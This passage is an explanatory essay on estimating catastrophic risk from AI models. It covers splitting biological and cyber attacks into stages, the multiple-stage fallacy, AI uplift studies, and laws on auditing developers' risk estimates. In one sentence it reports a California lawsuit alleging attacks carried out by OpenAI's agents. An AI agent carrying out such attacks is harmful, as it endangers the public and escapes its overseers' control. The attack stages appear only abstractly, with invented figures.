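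The experts may not have been estimating the same thing. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, and the worldwide collapse of democracy each as a catastrophe, so one expert might have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a financial crisis. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not real-world frequencies. Murray and colleagues also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

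Replacing the numbers with words wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Two assessors can both call a risk "low" when one means 0.01% and the other 1%, and never discover that they disagree. Murray and colleagues defend publishing specific figures because experts can then find exactly where they differ. The false precision comes mostly from reporting only the average, and a developer would prefer to report only the average if it fell just below the limit.

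Koessler and colleagues want uncertain estimates to inform decisions without determining them. When assessors' estimates are far apart, a company can use the reasons for the disagreement to decide what to investigate next. If the five assessors in the pooling example disagree because they expect different numbers of attackers, more tests of the model won't bring their estimates closer together. If they disagree about how much the model helps a novice, a trial like Active Site's might, and the company could wait for its results before deciding on the release.

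## Splitting a risk into separately assessed steps

The members of a panel usually answer the same question, so each can see whether a given answer would let the model pass. Decomposition replaces that question with narrower ones about the events that lead to the harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest it as a safeguard against artificially low estimates. Their example is a biological attack with five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A different assessor would judge how much an AI model helps at each stage, and nobody would judge the total. Someone would then combine the five answers.

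### Multiplying along a path and combining paths

If an attack needs every stage to succeed, its probability is the product of the stages' probabilities. Each of these has to be conditional, which means that it assumes success at all the earlier stages:

P(attack succeeds) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage 5 | stages 1 to 4)

The vertical bar stands for "given". The table uses invented probabilities for the five stages of one attempted attack.

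| | Ideation | Acquisition | Magnification | Formulation | Release | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.2% |
| Each a fifth higher | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.0% |
| Each a fifth lower | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.39% |

An AI model that made each of the five stages a fifth more likely to succeed would make the whole attack two and a half times as likely. Errors also compound. If five assessors each understated their stage by a fifth, which is a small error for expert judgement, the overall estimate would be too low by two-thirds. A true risk of 3.0% with the model's help would be estimated at 0.98%. Because the risk without the model is 1.2%, the model would appear to make an attack slightly less likely.

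Attackers may also have several ways to reach the same goal. If they can try each path independently, they fail only if every path fails:

P(at least one path succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

A second path with a 0.8% chance of success would raise the total from 1.2% to 2.0%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, distinguish this from a case in which attackers have to choose one path, for instance because trying it would expose them. An attacker who takes the first path 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time has a 1.08% chance of success, about half the 2.0% from trying both. Treating paths that share a stage as separate overstates the chance of success. If two routes each have an 80% chance of reaching a final stage that works half the time, the attack succeeds 48% of the time, but two separate paths with a 40% chance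 each would give 64%.

These formulas give the chance that one attempt succeeds. To estimate yearly risk, Murray and colleagues multiply that chance by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the damage from a successful attack.

### What an assessor of one stage can't see

Koessler and colleagues don't explain why separate assessors would produce more honest estimates, but the likely reason is that an assessor who sees only one stage can't tell which answer would change the decision. If the company in the example above had set a limit of 1%, someone asked for the overall chance would know that 1.2% fails and 0.9% passes. The assessor for formulation, who believes the chance is 40%, would have to answer 33% or less for the model to pass, but could work that out only by knowing the other four answers.

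The split hides how large an understatement would be needed, but every assessor still knows that a lower figure favours release. If five assessors all leaned slightly towards the company, the combined effect would be large. The split therefore works better against someone aiming for a particular total than against a general wish to please. The company could make it harder for assessors to favour it by mixing in questions about older models, or by asking about levels of ability rather than a named model. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind Murray and colleagues' methodology, does the latter. It asks experts what would happen if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty, and repeats the question for about five levels. An expert who wanted to help a future model pass would have to guess its level or lower all the answers.

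Whoever multiplies the assessors' probabilities together still sees all of them. If the developer does this, it could ask one assessor after another to reconsider until the overall risk estimate falls below the limit. An independent coordinator could prevent this by locking all the assessors' probabilities before anyone calculates the overall estimate.

Keeping assessors apart can also make their estimates inconsistent. The assessor for acquisition might imagine a well-funded group while the assessor for formulation imagines a single person working at home. Each estimate could be sensible, but multiplying them would not give the risk from either attacker. Murray and colleagues warn about this problem and keep the same experts for a whole risk model, because estimating some of its inputs helps them estimate the others. That makes the answers more coherent but gives up the secrecy that Koessler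 and colleagues' proposal depends on. A compromise would be to give all the assessors the same written description of the attackers and their plan, but not each other's numbers.

### Checking one stage at a time

An estimate for one step is easier to check than an estimate of the whole risk. Researchers can't test by experiment how likely a biological attack is next year, but they can measure whether a model helps people write a better plan for one stage or complete one harmless laboratory task. For cyberattacks, they can also compare a stage's estimated success rate with records of past incidents.

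Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates of this kind. They secretly changed three of 12 probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave all 12 to a cybersecurity expert to review. The expert objected to all three altered estimates. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data on past attacks. A biosecurity expert would have much less to compare the numbers with.

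The split also helps a company decide what to test. Halving the estimate for any one stage halves the total, so the stage with the widest range of plausible estimates affects the total most. If experts put magnification anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the total could vary ninefold, whereas disagreeing over whether release is 0.4 or 0.5 changes it by only a quarter. A reader given only the overall figure couldn't tell which stage the experts disagreed about.

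### When success at one stage predicts success at the next

The most common mistake is to multiply probabilities that were estimated without taking the earlier stages into account. Attackers who get through a difficult stage are usually more skilled, better funded or more patient than those who fail, so they are more likely to get through the next one.

Suppose a tenth of groups are skilled and have a 90% chance of completing each of five stages, while the rest have a 20% chance. An assessor who pictures the average group would estimate a 27% chance of success at every stage (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2). But by the later stages, most of the unskilled groups have dropped out.

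| Stage | Chance for the average group | Chance for groups that have got this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 43% |
| 3 | 27% | 68% |
| 4 | 27% | 84% |
| 5 | 27% | 88% |
| All five | 0.14% | 5.9% |

Multiplying the averages understates the risk by a factor of about 40, even though each average is correct. Separate assessors are especially likely to make this mistake, because the assessor for the fifth stage has no particular reason to think about who reaches it.

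A similar link exists between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who try it. If AI makes attacks easier, more people may attempt them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture this link. If experts estimate the number of attackers as though success were still unlikely, the result will be too low.

### Paths that nobody listed

A chain of stages covers only attacks that go through those stages. The combined estimate can include a "leak" term, the probability of reaching the same harm by a path the risk model leaves out. If the modeled path has a 1.2% chance of causing the harm and the omitted paths together have a 1% chance, the total is about 2.2%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

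Asking experts to guess the missing part doesn't work well either. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Their tree had six branches for specific reasons a car might not start, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to the last branch. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but the group put it at only 14%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

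Experts reviewing an AI developer's risk model could make the same error. If the model leaves out a way to carry out an attack, they will probably add too little to their risk estimates to account for it, even if they answer honestly and the developer doesn't hide the omission.

Sometimes the omission is deliberate and reasonable. Murray and colleagues' methodology sorts cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which allows 560 combinations, too many to model in detail. They recommend choosing representative ones, mostly of kinds that have been common in the past. They accept that this neglects new dangers, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI-driven malware, but argue that these probably account for a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be a fair assumption for ordinary cybercrime, but it is less suitable for catastrophes, where the main worry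 is often an attack without precedent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of AI are unprecedented by definition, so no historical record can suggest what their stages are.

### How the choice of steps changes the answer

How a company divides a question can change the answer even if nothing is left out. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people judge an event more likely when they consider its possible forms one by one. Asked directly, Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes at 58%. Their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so splitting the question made the estimate more accurate. But for unnatural causes, the same kind of split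 raised an estimate that was already too high, from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was about 8%.

A risk estimate tends to rise when an attack is split into alternative paths and fall when it is split into required stages. A developer that wanted a low figure could list every requirement separately and group all the alternative paths together, even if each question looked reasonable and the assessors answered honestly.

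A developer could also understate the risk by adding near-certain steps. Suppose it adds ten steps to the original example, each with a true probability of 99%. These should lower the total by about a tenth, but if cautious assessors put each at 90%, the total falls by 65%, from 1.2% to 0.42%. The developer could also include steps that are helpful but not essential to an attacker, or count the same obstacle twice. For instance, an attacker's chance of entering a network already reflects the chance of evading its defences, so a separate step for evasion would lower the estimate twice for the same obstacle.

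Murray and colleagues have rules against several of these errors. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack, and leave out steps that repeat an earlier obstacle. They divide a step until an expert can estimate it, but stop earlier if there are good data on the outcome and little information about how attackers achieve it. Experts can then estimate the outcome directly, which allows for methods nobody has listed. These rules leave room for judgement, so a company could still choose among several defensible splits after seeing which gives the lowest result. Publishing the split before assessors give any estimates would prevent that.

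### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician and journalist Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it the following year. Silver later wrote that his early estimates had been educated guesses rather than the output of a statistical model.

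The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. By listing enough stages and giving each a moderate-looking probability, a person can make almost anything seem unlikely. Yudkowsky says this happens because people don't account for how much success at the early stages should change their view of the later ones, are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook other ways of reaching the goal that would bypass some stages.

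Silver's forecast illustrates the first habit. A candidate who had survived intense scrutiny and won early primaries would be much stronger than the one Silver was assessing in August. If the six conditional probabilities had been 50%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, their product would have been 12%, which is six times Silver's estimate but still makes Trump an unlikely nominee.

The objection is serious for AI risk estimates because every bias it describes lowers the estimate, and a developer prefers a lower estimate. A company could present a long chain of steps as evidence of thoroughness, and each extra step would make the model look safer.

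Defenders of decomposition can reply that one surprising outcome doesn't refute a forecast, since events with a 2% chance do happen. A better reply is that people who judge a whole chain of events at once often overestimate its probability. In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws had a 48% chance of success, slightly below the 50% chance for the single draw. People seem to focus on the high chance at each step and overlook how quickly the combined chance falls. An assessor who reads a vivid description of a biological attack might overestimate its probability for the same reason, and assessing each stage separately would correct that.

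Bar-Hillel also found that people underestimated the chance of succeeding at least once in several unlikely attempts. This supports writing out alternative paths as well as required stages. The two kinds of split correct opposite errors, so a company that uses only one will leave the other error uncorrected.

Yudkowsky's criticism applies to the probabilities that people put into the formula. The formula is a law of probability and gives the right answer if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps and every path to the outcome is included. Readers can also dispute a specific step, as critics did with Silver's forecast, which they could not have done if he had published only the 2% total. These are good reasons to publish the separate steps, but they don't justify trusting the total more than its least reliable input.

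### OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats

Koessler and colleagues took their five stages from OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early attempt to measure how much an AI model helps at each stage. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, now long outdated. The experts given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

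Each participant worked alone for up to five hours and wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. They scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participant found it.

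With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students, though this might partly reflect the model's tendency to write long answers. Results varied by stage, and on magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts without it. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. On formulation, one of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached that score, compared with four of the 25 with it.

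OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and that none of the differences was statistically significant. A difference normally counts as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. But a researcher who runs many tests will get some significant results by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Five measures, five stages and two groups make 50 possible comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.1%.

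The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this correction was the wrong choice and hid a real effect. He argued that it suits a search through many unrelated possibilities, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether the model made people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy would have answered it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that such a test would have given a statistically significant result without the correction.

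Marcus is right that splitting the question into stages made the effect harder to establish. Each stage added tests, which raised the standard of proof, while the evidence for a general improvement was spread across the stages. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He stressed that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach the mark on formulation, but only five people in total did. If the model made no difference, at least four of those five would have been in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also compared the experts' better results on all five tasks to five coin tosses all landing heads, a one in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a slightly more capable group would tend to do better on every one.

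OpenAI had partly made the same point in its study before Marcus did. It warned that significance tests guard against false alarms, while in a test for dangerous abilities, missing a real danger could do far more harm. It also said that GPT-4 may increase experts' access to dangerous information. Not all readers took in this caution, and a forum post about the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, though its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism.

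The study couldn't have produced a risk estimate even with better statistics. A score from 1 to 10 isn't a probability, and writing down a plan is much easier than carrying it out. OpenAI also had good security reasons to use a different biological agent for each task, but this meant that no participant's five answers described one attack, so nobody could combine the five results into a chain of steps.

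### A laboratory trial with two answers

The trial at Active Site, whose results surprised forecasters, tested practical work instead of written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a sequence of three core tasks and for individual tasks, and the two sets of results seem to support different conclusions.

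Four of the 77 novices with access to AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet-only group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned in advance. When they divided the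 tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The two results are compatible, because both ranges include no effect as well as a substantial benefit. The whole-sequence result is more relevant to an attack than the task-level results are, but it is less informative because it rests on only nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

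The improvement AI gives on a typical task can't be multiplied across a sequence of tasks, because it describes novices in general and not those who had already succeeded at the previous task. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three tasks, multiplying would make success on the whole sequence 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues' statistical model put the improvement for the core sequence at only 1.32 times.

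Larger trials would be expensive, as the invented five-stage attack shows. Researchers would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 48% at one stage. They would need about 1,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the resulting rise from 1.2% to 3.0% for the whole attack, because so few people in either group would succeed. Recording progress through smaller steps, as Hong and colleagues did, provides more information per participant.

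The trial also didn't require participants to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the tasks into one project, so even those who finished all three tasks might have failed to carry out the whole process. On the other hand, the novices had only a few hours of training in using AI, and the models dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. A developer that cited the 5.2% and 6.6% as proof that its latest model is harmless would be ignoring this warning and the width of the interval.

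### A linked model of cyberattacks

SaferAI's study of cyberattacks goes further than either of these studies by linking the stages to an estimate of damage. Murray and colleagues built nine such risk models, ranging from simple email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They based the stages on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, such as gaining initial access and stealing data. Nine experts judged one type of ransomware attack for the study.

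For each risk model, the researchers first estimated the risk without AI from incident reports, case studies and statistics, most of them from before criminals used AI widely. An outside expert reviewed the figures. The researchers then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. Experts estimated each stage on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, which avoids the most common mistake. The questions also specified the AI model's ability, so the answers partly accounted for a better model helping at several stages at once.

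In seven of the nine cases, the best AI models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained the increase across the cases, so a developer that measured only the chance of success would have missed part of it. AI seemed to help most with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though the effect varied widely within each category.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probability of each stage. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Even so, dividing the attack into smaller stages would not remove most of the disagreement. The same is probably true of biological attacks.

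The study's weakest part is how it connects tests to stages. It measures an AI model's ability with two sets of hacking problems, and neither covers skills such as deceiving employees, so experts had to guess those from the model's technical ability. For eight of the nine risk models, the simulated experts estimated AI's effect, and one human expert checked their estimates for implausible values. The study is more useful as a demonstration that assessors can write down a complete chain, with every assumption open to challenge, than as a measure of how dangerous AI-assisted hacking is.

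### Rules for sound use

Assessors need questions that are conditional on success in the earlier steps. If asked "How likely is magnification to succeed?", they may picture an average group rather than the groups that remain, so a better question is "Of 100 groups that have completed acquisition with this model's help, how many would complete magnification?" When a stage is almost certain to succeed, it can also help to ask how many groups would fail, because an assessor who hesitates to write 99% may be comfortable saying that one group in 100 would fail. The coordinator should describe the remaining groups in the same words to every assessor, without revealing anyone's figures.

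A separate team should look for missing paths before seeing the company's list, since the fault-tree experiments suggest that a list makes people forget what isn't on it. Comparing two independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many paths both teams missed. If one team lists 12 paths, another lists ten, and eight appear on both lists, the second team has found two-thirds of the first team's paths. If it has also found two-thirds of all paths, there are about 15, of which the two teams have found 14. If only four paths appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 30 paths, of which the teams had found 18. Teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. The company should then publish an explicit allowance for unlisted paths instead of leaving it at zero.

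Finally, a different group of assessors should estimate the whole risk without seeing the chain. These assessors can see what their answer implies for the release, so their figure is easier to steer and shouldn't replace the calculated one. But comparing the two can reveal a mistake. If the group estimates 5% and the chain gives 1.2%, either could be right, because raising the probability of each of the five stages by a third would close the gap. The company would have to find out whether the group had thought of another path, imagined more capable attackers or given too much weight to a vivid scenario. It should decide before seeing either figure how large a gap would delay the release, since otherwise it could adopt whichever estimate was lower.

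## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Laws on advanced AI mostly regulate developers' procedures for managing risk. A typical law requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it will assess and limit severe risks. An auditor can establish whether the developer followed its framework without assessing whether its risk estimate is sound.

In an earlier example, a company's analysts cut their estimate of the added risk of a biological attack from 1% to 0.03% a year. Suppose the company's framework requires a written estimate before each release, reasons for every input and a decision by the chief executive. An auditor who found all three on file would report full compliance, whether the true figure was 0.03% or 1%.

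Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, separates this kind of compliance audit from three other checks that a law could require. An assessor can repeat the developer's capability tests, test the model's safeguards by attacking them, or judge whether the framework is adequate for the risks it covers. Schwab considers the adequacy check the most important and the hardest, because there is no authoritative standard for a good framework. A framework that let a company count its competitors' models in the baseline might fail this check even if the company followed it fully.

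The table compares the main laws by what they require of the estimate and of the people who check it.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer estimate risk? | Yes; companies that sign the Code estimate likelihood and severity | It must assess catastrophic risk, but chooses the form | Its framework must cover catastrophic risk | No |
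| Who checks? | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions; the European Commission can investigate | No outside check required | No outside check required | An approved auditor, if a company hires one |
| Who selects and pays the checker? | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, if it uses one | The company under audit |
| What becomes public? | Summaries, where necessary | The framework and summaries of assessments, with redactions | The framework | The state's criteria and details of registered auditors |
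| What can follow a false or careless estimate? | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The auditor can lose its status |

### The European Union

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it does not prescribe a form of estimate. The detail is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another adequate way of complying with the Act. Anthropic,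 Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined.

Signatories promise to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can use numbers, ranges or words, so "unlikely" and "high impact" is an acceptable estimate. They must also define in advance what level of risk they will accept, but can do so mainly in terms of a model's capabilities. They send a full report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the estimates, the reasoning behind them and random samples of the model's output in tests. Officials can therefore review the argument and some of the data, while the public gets at most a summary.

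The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer may go without them if it shows that its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that already counts as a safe reference. It may also go without them if it searches early enough and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

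Both exceptions are reasonable, since testing every minor update would waste scarce expertise and a developer can't hire evaluators if none are available. But a developer that understated the risk of one model could use it as the reference for later models and avoid outside tests of those too. The search exception lets the developer set the terms of the job, and good evaluators might decline an offer of four days with limited access.

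Even where the requirement applies, it covers tests of the model, not the whole risk estimate. An evaluator might measure how much a model helps a novice without considering how many groups would attempt an attack. The developer would still choose that number. The developer also selects the evaluator.

The Commission has stronger powers than the evaluators. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access, or gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Negligence covers a team that sincerely believed a low risk estimate but did careless work. It is easier to prove than dishonesty, but the Commission would still have to show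 what a careful developer would have done, and there is no settled standard for that.

### California's rule on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, comply with it, and release summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack.

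The company has to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it can comply by reporting that it involved none. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. Because companies have much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. This should produce information for better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models. Two contributors joined AI developers after finishing their work on the report. Tino Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI.

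SB 53 applies directly to risk estimates in one respect. It forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement could still break the law.

The rule will be easiest to enforce against false statements of fact. Suppose a company reports that its filters cover every conversation when they don't. The state's Attorney General could prove from usage records that the statement was false, and a court would then ask whether the company had good reason to believe it. An estimated yearly risk of 0.03% is much harder to prove false, because ten years without an incident would be almost as likely if the true risk were 1%. The Attorney General would need other evidence, such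 as a draft in which the company's own experts gave a much higher number and nobody explained the change.

Accurate but vague wording is even harder to challenge. Anthropic said its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two, which was consistent with the factor of 1.97 that METR calculated from private figures. The Attorney General might argue that readers imagined a much lower number, but would also have to show that the difference was material to catastrophic risk, and even METR considered that risk low.

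Enforcement depends on someone noticing a discrepancy. SB 53 helps by protecting certain employees who report serious risks and requiring companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. It also creates a channel for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025).

In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the state alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Because the case concerns attacks that OpenAI's agents carried out, the state can cite actual events, which it could not do in a dispute over a forecast. The allegations are still unproven.

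### California's auditor laws

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 directs the state to approve "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces the text of that law, which rules out any such requirement, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

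Under SB 813, the company under assessment may pay the verifier at market rates as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The state must also consider whether a verifier reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. These rules would stop a company from promising a bonus for a favourable report, but not from hiring a more lenient verifier the following year, which was the problem with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

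AB 1405 also restricts individual auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and must turn down work if a financial or other relationship would reasonably seem to impair their independence. The registry will let people report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for the company within 12 months before or after an audit. The final law drops those fixed periods, so an auditor could audit a company leniently and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

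Legislators also narrowed what counts as an audit. An earlier draft of SB 813 covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted definition covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Approved verifiers must know how to assess risk, but both laws define the audit as a compliance audit.

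The verifier criteria were originally due in January 2028 and the registry in January 2029, but Newsom made both deadlines earlier. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the criteria are now due by May 1, 2027, and key work on the registry by December 1, 2027. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements.

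### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must also describe how they use outside assessors to evaluate catastrophic risk, but Schwab points out that a developer could satisfy this duty equally well by using a rigorous evaluator or a "cursory tick-box" consultant. The law does not require developers to give the assessors' findings to the regulator.

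Schwab also argues that the law encourages companies to promise little, because a company that violates its own framework breaks the law. This gives developers a reason to weaken their commitments, in addition to the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise on absolute risk. SB 53 creates the same incentive, but it requires a company to publish its reasons for any material change to its framework.

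Schwab wants New York to accredit assessors and to require assessments before training as well as after release. Some dangers arise during training or internal use. By the time of release, the company has also spent the money on training, which strengthens its interest in a low risk estimate. An assessor who examined the plan for a training run could object before the company had much to lose by changing it.

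Illinois's SB 315 is similar to New York's law but also requires audits from 2028. Auditors checking compliance could find out whether developers keep their published promises, such as running the tests they said they would run. They could detect an understated risk estimate only if they could also question the scenarios, the inputs and the framework itself.

### National and international proposals

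The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. Its main commitments are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that made a careless risk estimate would face embarrassment at most. An auditor of internal controls can confirm that a company has a procedure for estimating risk, but does not have to make a second estimate.

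AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Those reports would give the government information that the RAISE Act lets companies withhold. But developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, so AI Frontiers expects the verifiers to face the same conflict of interest as other auditors whose clients can replace them.

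The bill draws on what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". In such a market, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than legislators do, and that competition keeps their methods up to date. However, the regulators compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer the one that approves its models fastest. The government would have to revoke licences often enough to deter leniency, which would require it to recognise when a risk estimate is too low.

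Nearly 30 countries outside the United States have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. The statement does not oblige developers to admit evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, hopes these countries and California could use their combined economic influence to persuade the largest AI companies to accept such evaluations. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects that an international system will be very difficult to create before the United States has its own.

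### What California's experts recommended

California may be the first to replace voluntary audits with a state-controlled system. When Newsom sped up the auditor laws in September, he also asked for recommendations on stronger rules by November 16. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals under consideration. One would place a verification organization inside each frontier company for regular audits, and another would have such organizations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file with the state. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the ideas were in a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

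The state published the resulting 85-page report on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it, including Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Under the September proposal, a verification organization would have checked risk assessments against standards it considered adequate. Under the November plan, the state would write the standards, making it harder for a developer to choose a verifier with lenient ones.

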